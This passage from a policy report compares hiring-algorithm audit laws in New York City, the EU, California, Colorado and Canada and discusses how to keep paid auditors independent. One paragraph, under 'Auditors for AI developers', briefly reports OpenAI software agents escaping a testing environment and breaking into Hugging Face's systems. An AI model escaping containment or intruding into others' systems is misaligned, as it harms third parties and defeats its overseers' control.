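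For 70% of the impact ratios the researchers could test in this way, the lowest possible value was below 0.8. That doesn't mean 70% broke the four-fifths rule, because, as the researchers acknowledge, the missing people are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. The result depends heavily on which groups the missing people belonged to, and readers have to guess that.

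### Repairs to the law

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws of this kind. On missing data, they want auditors to publish the selection rate among people whose race or sex is unknown, and to give a range for every impact ratio.

Other recommendations would make audits easier to find and compare. Employers would send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. Old audits would stay online in a machine-readable format, with the version of the tool and the dates of the data. The researchers also want auditors to explain where their data came from, measure disparities across the whole range of scores and consider more groups, such as disabled people. Auditors would get greater access to the tool and clear guidelines for any verdict they gave. Each report would also identify who at the company had reviewed the results and describe how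 the company makes decisions about bias.

Their most important proposal may be that an employer register a satisfactory audit with the agency before it starts using a tool, which would make a missing audit much easier to notice. Registration alone wouldn't end null compliance as long as employers can decide that their tools fall outside the law. The city could address this by requiring every large employer to declare what hiring software it uses and how much weight it gives the output, whether or not the tool needs an audit.

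### The state audits the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told the city council, in testimony on another bill, that it had not received a significant number of complaints about Local Law 144 and would continue its "education-first approach". Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement system ineffective. DLA Piper reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

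*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers published the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm has an interest in how the city judges such audits.

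The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU. They had all published an audit, so they were probably among the employers that took the law most seriously. The review could not show how many other employers used a covered tool without having it audited.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but received hardly any. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's number for information and complaints, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

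An applicant also can't complain about a tool unless she knows it scored her, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to tell her. The small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

The department had a workbook for investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but used neither in its decisions on the 32 companies. The Comptroller also found that the department had done very little to inform employers or the public, despite its "education-first approach".

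Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller, however, concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely attempted them. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have enforced the law more actively without changing it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to go much beyond responding to complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better training, more thorough reviews of audits, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

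But the department refused to study why so few people complained, to create a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. Better reviews of published audits would not affect an employer that has published nothing, and the department would still need a complaint to find that employer.

### Enforcement in 2026

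Sam Levine became the department's commissioner soon after the Comptroller's report. He previously directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget, staff and technical abilities. The department has a new research and analytics division, which could help it find violations without waiting for complaints.

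In May, Hoodline (2026) reported on a city council bill by Julie Won to create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would take online complaints about AI used in hiring, housing and credit, and recommend enforcement. Supporters said it would address gaps in enforcing the hiring law. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

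In a speech in the autumn, Levine set out a strategy for AI based on enforcing the city's existing laws and strengthening its ability to challenge technology companies, as reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

It is less clear how this has affected employers under Local Law 144. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a summary for employers published in August, mentions no fine and says enforcement could become stricter if the department acts on the Comptroller's recommendations. In November, WilmerHale named algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advised companies to list their automated employment decision tools. Law firms earn money by helping companies prepare for enforcement, so their warnings are better evidence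 of concern among employers than of penalties.

### The case for the law

Despite its faults, the law has made public a kind of information that employers had rarely published. Gerchick and colleagues could compare audits of tools from 22 vendors, posted by 31 organisations, without any company's agreement, whereas Bommasani and colleagues had depended on the cooperation of pymetrics. Outsiders could discover the embarrassing silent duplicates, random test scores and impact ratios above 1 because employers had to publish their audits. The Comptroller's staff also used published audits to show that the city's reviews were inadequate.

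The required figures also improve on those in some voluntary audits, including the one that pymetrics paid for, by covering combinations of race and sex. An auditor may, however, omit the impact ratio of a very small group. An employer that checked only for differences between men and women would have missed every ratio below 0.8 in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

The law has also created work for auditors and given them experience that could be useful under later laws. Many of its weaknesses are easy to fix, since a public register or a count of selected applicants whose race is unknown would cost little compared with an audit.

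The evidence doesn't show whether applicants are better off. Wright and colleagues conclude that null compliance makes it impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Some employers avoided the tools altogether, even when nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That may have spared some applicants an unfair score, but it also left more of the decision to recruiters, whose biases employers aren't legally required to disclose.

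## What do other laws require?

New York City's law is unusual because it requires private employers to have their software tested by an outsider. Most other laws let an organisation check itself, or only make it answer to a court or regulator if its software harms someone. The European Union requires outside audits of the largest online platforms, but lets most makers of hiring, lending and welfare software assess their own products. Colorado and California rely mainly on notices, records and liability. Canada's federal government requires its departments to assess a system before they use it.

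| Law | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Against what | What the public sees | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: product assessment | Selling a "high-risk" system | Usually the company that made it | Rules on risk, data, documents, human oversight and accuracy | An entry in a database, but not the assessment | The company must fix the fault; authorities can fine it or order withdrawal |
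| EU AI Act: fundamental-rights assessment | First use by a public body, a provider of public services, or some lenders and insurers | The organisation using the system | Likely harm to people's rights | A summary, if a public authority uses the system | No automatic ban |
| EU Digital Services Act | Having 45 million monthly users in the EU | An audit firm that the platform pays | The Act's duties and any codes the platform has joined | The audit report, without confidential parts | A written response within a month; possible fines |
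| California employment rules | Discrimination through an automated tool | A state agency or court | Anti-discrimination law | Nothing, unless a case becomes public | Liability |
| California privacy rules | An important decision with little human involvement | The business | Its own comparison of benefits and privacy risks | A notice, but not the assessment | Enforcement by the state |
| Colorado | Software that materially influences an important decision | The attorney general, case by case | Duties to notify, keep records and offer review | A notice that software is in use | Usually 60 days to correct the violation, then penalties |
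| Canada | A federal department automating a decision | The department, with peer review of riskier systems | A scored questionnaire | The completed questionnaire | Stricter safeguards, but no fine |

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and education, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Others are part of products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider and an organisation that uses it is a deployer. If pymetrics had sold its games under this law, it would have been the provider and each employer a deployer.

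Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps for a provider that does the assessment itself. The provider verifies that its quality management complies with the Act, examines its technical documents to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that it designed and developed the system as those documents describe. It then signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database.

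The Act requires providers to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. Two vendors could therefore find the same disparity and reach different conclusions about whether they comply.

Annex III has eight points, and the first covers biometric systems, such as those that recognise emotions from people's faces. For the other seven, which include hiring, credit and welfare, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires self-assessment without a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess products). Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies are also responsible for evaluating hiring and welfare systems, but Article 43 gives them no such role.

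According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while hiring and welfare systems pose different kinds of risk. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven points, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough competent notified bodies.

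An outside body, known as a notified body, must assess some biometric systems. A provider that has fully applied official European standards can choose between assessing itself and hiring a notified body. If no suitable standards or equivalent specifications exist, or the provider has not followed them, it must use a notified body. It can choose which one, unless the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, in which case a public authority carries out the assessment.

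For AI in regulated products, the product's safety law sets the procedure. Many medical devices need assessment by a notified body under that law, but the 2026 amendments clarify that adding AI to a product does not by itself create this requirement.

Self-assessment is quick and relatively cheap, and the provider can correct a fault before anyone loses a job or a loan. But the provider has a commercial reason to interpret vague requirements generously. Even an honest provider can miss a disparity, as pymetrics did when it averaged its results across employers. Authorities can inspect the documents later, order a company to withdraw a system, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documents through those authorities, but applicants cannot, so they depend on an official having a reason to inspect them.

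A provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. For a system that keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This avoids a new assessment after every update, but a broad enough plan could exempt changes that affect who gets selected.

### Assessments by the organisations that use a system

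The Act also requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on people's fundamental rights, because a provider can't foresee how every customer will use its product. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* lists the deployers covered as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. They must do this assessment before they first use the system. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions education, healthcare, social services and housing as public services that private organisations may provide.

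The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom the system could affect, and how it might harm them. It also explains how staff will supervise the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. The organisation must send the results to a national authority. An unfavourable assessment doesn't automatically prevent the organisation from using the system.

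A city government that screens job applicants with high-risk software would need such an assessment, but a supermarket using the same software generally would not, even though its rejected applicants could suffer the same harm.

The 2026 amendments let an organisation refer to parts of an existing data-protection impact assessment instead of repeating the work, which will save time for organisations that already comply with data-protection law. This would not have helped the Dutch police much with iTrechter, the system for selecting suspicious cars, because they had never done the data-protection assessment. The amendments also require the Commission's AI Office to provide a questionnaire template.

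### New dates and old systems

None of these high-risk assessments is compulsory yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The reasons given in the Omnibus's preamble are late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

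The amendments also clarify an exemption for older systems. If a vendor sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Under this exemption, companies don't have to reassess every product already on the market, but they also have an incentive to launch just before the deadline. Worse, a vendor that redesigns a model to remove a disparity might lose the exemption.

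Another amendment makes it easier to find such disparities. Auditors often don't know applicants' race, and EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process this data to detect and correct bias if less sensitive data wouldn't be enough. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, but does not require them to look for bias.

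Under one of the conditions, the organisation must ensure that the sensitive data are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Read literally, this could prevent an employer from giving the data to an independent auditor. The auditor might have to give the employer a program to run and rely on the totals the employer returns, which would make a dishonest answer harder to detect.

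### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires audits that are much broader than New York's tables of impact ratios. Under Article 37, every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an outside audit at least once a year. Most of the audited systems rank posts, products and advertisements instead of deciding whether someone gets a job or a benefit, but the law still provides experience of broad, compulsory audits.

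The platform chooses and pays the auditor. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, such as explaining how its recommendations work, assessing risks to fundamental rights and elections, and taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps to reduce those risks.

The report includes an overall opinion (positive, positive with comments, or negative), and under the Commission's detailed rules a negative conclusion on any one duty makes it negative. Because the overall opinion is the same whether a platform fails one duty or twenty, a reader who wants to compare platforms has to study the separate conclusions.

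The first reports appeared in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote many of them. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a specialist firm. The auditors found failures as well as compliance. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating at the same platform, so readers had no independent opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

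A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must publish the audit report, its own risk assessment and this reply within three months of receiving the report, though it can remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. The Commission also keeps a list of the services that must have an audit, so a platform, unlike an employer in New York, can't escape notice by publishing nothing.

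*Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021), written while the law was still a proposal, warned that auditors could become too close to the few large companies that pay them. Loose wording in the criteria also lets a weak audit comply, as it does in the US standard for DNA software. For example, an auditor can easily check whether a platform has published its terms, but not whether its protection of elections is "proportionate".

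The two EU laws overlap when a platform contains a high-risk AI system. The 2026 amendments put the AI Office in charge of such systems, but under their preamble, the examination of these systems starts with the platform's risk assessment, safeguards and yearly audit. The quality of the platform audits could therefore affect enforcement of the AI Act too.

### California: liability and privacy

California has two sets of rules on automated decisions. The first extends employment discrimination law and, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, has made it unlawful since 1 October 2025 for an employer to use an automated system that discriminates on a protected characteristic. The regulations cover any tool that assists or replaces human judgement in screening, ranking or evaluating candidates, so an employer can't avoid them by giving a score slightly less weight, as it can in New York.

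The regulations do not require an audit, but they give employers a reason to get one. If a rejected applicant brings a case, relevant evidence includes whether the employer tested for bias and took steps to prevent discrimination. The employer must also keep data from the system for four years, so an expert may be able to calculate selection rates long after the decision.

Liability covers harms that no checklist anticipated. It also applies to the actual outcome, so an employer can't defend a discriminatory tool merely by pointing to a certificate. But it works only after someone has been harmed, suspected the software and found the means to complain. An applicant who sees only her own rejection can't detect a disparity in selection rates, which appears only in the records of hundreds of people.

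A thorough test helps an employer that acts on the result, but a report of a serious disparity that managers ignored could help the applicant win. This risk gives employers a reason not to test. California's rules weaken that reason by making the absence of testing relevant too.

The second set of rules comes from the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, which completed them in September 2025. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology.

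These privacy rules apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter reads each résumé alongside the software's score, the privacy rules might not apply to the tool, but the employment rules still would.

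A business covered by the privacy rules must tell people beforehand that it will use the technology and, on request, explain how it reached a decision about them. People can generally opt out, with exceptions, such as when the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The business must also assess whether the privacy risks outweigh the benefits. It must give the agency information about its assessments, and the full report if asked, but it doesn't have to publish any of this.

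This assessment applies to many companies that would never hire an auditor, but each company decides how to weigh its own benefits against the risks to other people. According to Pillsbury's summary, California will require companies that trade in personal data to have an independent audit every three years from 2028, while an employer that uses such data to reject applicants can assess itself.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required employers to tell workers about automated decisions, and legislators set aside a broader bill on transparency and accountability. But in July 2026, lawmakers were advancing further requirements for testing and transparency, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

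### Colorado replaces assessment with notice

Colorado passed a much more demanding law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the old law would have required companies to take reasonable care with high-risk systems and to assess the systems' impact every year. The new law drops both duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

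The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential public services, with broad exemptions for insurers and healthcare organisations. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Unlike New York's law, it would therefore cover an employer that gives equal weight to a game-based test, a résumé and an interview.

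Vendors must tell their customers a system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, and its known risks and limits. The customer must notify people before using the system. If the decision goes against someone, the customer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask for the system's name and version and the kinds of data it used, and can ask to correct inaccurate data.

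She can also request a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the main evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. But the organisation has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An average pymetrics position would have produced about 1,000 negative recommendations, and an employer might well argue that reviewing so many was unreasonable.

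The law doesn't require anyone to calculate a selection rate. A woman the software ranked too low will learn that it influenced the decision, but not that it also ranked most other women too low. The law is therefore better at correcting individual mistakes, such as a missing degree in someone's record, than at revealing discrimination against a group.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first, except when it was deliberate or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. That is very little for a law covering employers, landlords, banks and schools across the state, so enforcement may depend heavily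 on complaints, as it has in New York. However, people in Colorado should at least receive a notice that gives them a reason to complain.

People can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and complying with the new law is not a defence. In such a case, the court must divide the fault between the vendor and the organisation that used the software. The vendor is liable only if its customer used the system as intended, and neither side can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. This gives vendors a direct reason to test their products, and could help an employer that has asked its vendor for a better model and not received one.

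Both states also face federal pressure. According to Pillsbury, a December 2025 presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national policy. Pillsbury mentions rules on algorithmic discrimination as a possible source of conflict.

### Canada assesses its own systems first

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before a department starts using a system to make or support an administrative decision, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This is a questionnaire that covers, for example, whom the decision affects, how easily officials could reverse it, and where the data come from.

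The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers scores up to 25% of the maximum, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV everything above. Higher levels bring stricter requirements. At level II and above, an expert must review the system, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

A department can lower its risk score by describing good safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the questionnaire reduces the score by 15%. A system that scores 55% would then fall to about 47%, moving from level III to level II. Describing good safeguards could thus remove the requirement that a human make the final decision, which may be the most important safeguard.

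The department must publish the completed assessment, so journalists and researchers can challenge its answers. This is a clear advantage over California's private assessments and the EU's unpublished ones. The department can also abandon a bad idea before it buys or builds anything. Acting on an auditor's objections after that would be much more expensive.

The officials who want the system also answer the assessment's questions, and they may not foresee how it will behave with real people. There is no fine for a poor assessment. The directive doesn't cover companies or provincial governments. Publication helps only if departments comply. In 2024, for example, the Dutch government's public register was missing most of the government's AI systems.

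### What happens to the same disparity

The consequences of using the imaginary hiring tool that recommended 60% of men and 45% of women would differ greatly under these laws. In New York, the employer could keep using the tool after publishing its impact ratio of 0.75. In the EU, from December 2027, the vendor of a new tool would have to look for the disparity and address it, but an applicant might never hear of it. In Colorado, a rejected woman would learn that software had influenced the decision, but not how it treated women in general. In California, the employer could have to defend the disparity in court, but only if someone brought a case.

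These approaches could support each other. The woman would learn from a notice like Colorado's that she had something to complain about, and records like California's would provide the data for a test. An outside auditor could run that test before anyone had to sue. No law described here combines all three for hiring software, so a serious disparity can still go unnoticed.

### Auditors for AI developers

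Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed US federal legislation would require audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. These audits concern a developer's control over its general-purpose models, whereas an audit of a decision system concerns how one tool affects the people it is used to assess. Goyal and colleagues also describe an outside investigation of OpenAI after its software agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. A developer could pass a much better security audit than this even if an employer were using its model to reject applicants unfairly.

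## How can paid auditors be kept independent and competent?

A company that pays for its own audit can influence the result without asking anyone to lie. It chooses the auditor, decides which product she will examine, supplies most of the evidence and often controls what the public may read. It can also hire someone else next time. An auditor who charges $50,000 a year and expects to keep a client for five more years could lose $250,000 by writing a harsh report, and she has no financial reason to avoid a lenient one unless somebody checks her work.

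Vague criteria make this worse. Raji and colleagues warn that certificates of companies' social and environmental performance can be granted without real scrutiny because nobody has defined exactly what the certifier is checking.

An independent auditor can still be incompetent. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit firm Parity, said that plenty of people would call something an audit, build a nice website and "rake in cash with no standards".

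### HireVue's audit and its press release

When ORCAA audited HireVue's candidate-screening software in 2020, the company had already attracted heavy criticism, including a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about its analysis of candidates' faces.

According to its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's software, a ready-made assessment for students and other people early in their careers. The algorithms scored recorded interview answers and games in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments HireVue builds for particular clients.

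ORCAA's auditors interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They asked how the algorithm could fail each group, then agreed with HireVue on steps to address the main concerns. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that they did not analyse the code or training data. HireVue told The Markup that it had not limited their access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on the people affected.

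ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also found that the software sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score, and that this rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and began scoring them automatically, which closed the gap in referrals. This doesn't show that the new scores were fairer to those candidates than a human reviewer would have been. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word about which steps it had completed.

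In January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted this conclusion in a press release, but changed "The assessments", by which ORCAA meant the ready-made ones it had examined, to "[HireVue] assessments". HireVue also said that the audit covered an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), only about 20% of HireVue's customers used its predictive scoring.

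In a Fast Company article reposted by Low (2021), Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" to suggest that the audit had cleared its many assessments of bias. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied to VentureBeat that the company had mischaracterised the results. Its chief data scientist told The Markup that the press release had stated the audit's scope, that ORCAA had asked to study a single use, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take.

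This fairly answers the charge that HireVue hid the scope, but it does not explain why the company described the case as representative when its auditor had not. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, was best placed to correct the public account, but she said she could not comment on the audit. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, linked the dispute to the lack of legal standards for releasing results.

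The press release also said that the two companies would continue to work together. Nothing suggests that the relationship affected ORCAA's findings, but an outsider cannot rule it out.

### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing, because the company "can claim credit without doing the work". Even an honest, careful audit of one product can have the same effect if the company advertises it as an audit of everything it sells.

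A misleading audit can be worse than none, because an employer who trusts it may stop checking the tool's results and a regulator may look for problems elsewhere. *Who Audits the Auditors?* warns that claims to have been audited are hard to verify and may therefore worsen bias and harm. Chowdhury said she had declined work when companies demanded to review an audit before its public release, but an auditor with few clients may find it hard to refuse.

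### A market created by law

Laws that require audits create clients who only need a report and have no interest in the findings. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann argue that the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act are turning a research practice into a market that the large accounting firms, which already have the clients and staff, are well placed to capture. The paper warns that the firms may reduce ambitious research methods to standard procedures, or weaken them through subcontracting and tight deadlines.

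The first audits of large platforms partly support this. EY and KPMG did many of them, but X and Wikipedia's foundation chose other firms. A large accounting firm can more easily afford to lose one client than a start-up can. But it may also hope to sell that client tax advice, consulting and software, so the client can threaten to withhold more than the audit fee.

### What financial auditing has tried

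Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing for reforms, including professional auditors, common standards and government oversight. Accountants have worked under most of the proposed remedies for decades, with mixed results.

The simplest safeguard is to forbid auditors from doing other business with the companies they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year, and in 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling certain services, such as bookkeeping, to the US public companies they audit. A similar rule for algorithm auditors would stop someone from advising a vendor on how to reduce bias in a model and then judging whether the advice worked. The auditor would still depend on the vendor for the audit fee. EY audited the German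 payments company Wirecard for about a decade before €1.9 billion of its supposed cash proved to be missing in 2020.

Waiting periods address a different temptation, the hope of a job with the client. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Rotation also limits the value of pleasing a client. US rules require the lead audit partner to change every five years, and EU rules generally require large listed companies to change firms after ten. If the auditor in the opening example had to leave after this year's audit, she would have no later fees from that client to lose. However, her replacement would have to learn the system from scratch and might miss things that she would have noticed.

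Letting a third party choose the auditor removes more of auditors' incentive to please the companies they audit. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and co-authors ran on pollution audits at several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, although the true figure was 59%. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone.

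Assigning auditors centrally doesn't ensure that there are enough of them, though. A central body appoints the auditors for nearly all English local councils and similar organisations, yet they finished only about 1% of the audits for 2022–23 on time, partly because of a shortage of qualified staff. Audits of algorithms could easily suffer from the same shortage.

An oversight board can inspect auditors' work after they finish. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the 2002 law also created, does this for audits of public companies. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks risky audits, so the figure can't be applied to all audits, but it is discouraging after two decades of inspections.

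How well inspections deter false reports depends on how often they happen and how large the penalties are. Suppose a board rechecks one audit in 20 and detects every false report among those it rechecks. The penalty would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh the $250,000 that the auditor in the opening example could lose by being honest. Losing the right to practise would be enough for a firm with more than 20 such clients, but not for one with fewer. More frequent checks would make smaller penalties effective.

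Accreditation tests auditors before they start work, which could keep out unqualified people. The test has to measure the skills auditors need, and the law would have to let journalists and community groups examine systems without passing it.

Liability lets people who relied on a false report sue the auditor. Lam and colleagues note that algorithm auditors may already face liability for false assurance, and that the absence of standard practices adds to this risk. Courts can judge an accountant's work against detailed professional standards, but there is little comparable guidance for bias audits. Rejected applicants would also struggle to use this remedy, because most have never read the report and so did not rely on it. Severe penalties can also reduce the choice of auditors. The number of large accounting firms fell from five to four when Arthur Andersen collapsed after a 2002 criminal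 conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned.

Finally, the law can protect people who investigate the auditee without being paid by it. Financial Times journalists published evidence against Wirecard while its auditor was still approving the accounts, and in 2019 the German financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. A legal defence for good-faith testing would protect US researchers from claims for breach of contract, with little harm to the public. Outsiders would still lack access to internal records, so they could supplement paid auditors but not replace them.

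### Certificates for organisations and certifiers

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have built a certification system that combines some of these remedies. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and justify any it omits, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results.

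A certificate confirms that the organisation meets these requirements, not that a particular model is accurate or fair. The standard sets no maximum disparity between groups, so a vendor could in principle hold a certificate while selling a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6, as long as it had assessed and dealt with the risk as its procedures required. An employer who sees the certificate in an advertisement might not realise this.

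ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. It builds on an older standard for certifiers of all management systems. Certifiers must have audit teams that understand AI and its risks, and must allow enough time for each audit. The older standard prohibits them from selling management-system consulting to the organisations they certify. Someone who has advised a client generally has to wait two years before auditing it.

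These rules limit conflicts of interest, and national accreditation bodies can check whether certifiers follow them. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and can look for a more lenient one.

### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate people who audit AI. Neither law orders anyone to undergo an audit.

The final text of California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a public register of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Earlier drafts covered only audits required by a state statute. The final definition also includes voluntary audits, but it is unclear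 whether it includes a simple test of selection rates, which measures a tool's results rather than the company's controls.

To register, auditors have to list any certifications, the laws they audit against and the standards they use, and explain the basis for any claims about the reliability of their methods. They must assign people with the necessary skills, but there is no exam, and the agency does not have to test those skills beforehand. Its website must state that registration is not an endorsement by California. But auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, where clients could easily mistake it for an endorsement.

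Registered auditors may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but they may charge an ordinary audit fee. They can't audit their own work. They must give the auditee a signed report that describes the results, possible remedies and any gaps in the evidence, and keep their records for ten years. They may not stop their employees from reporting violations to the authorities or retaliate against those who do. This protects a junior auditor who sees her manager soften a finding, but not an employee of the auditee who knows that the data are false.

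None of these rules would have prevented HireVue's press release. ORCAA's report already described its limits, and the law does not regulate how a company advertises an audit or require anyone to publish the report.

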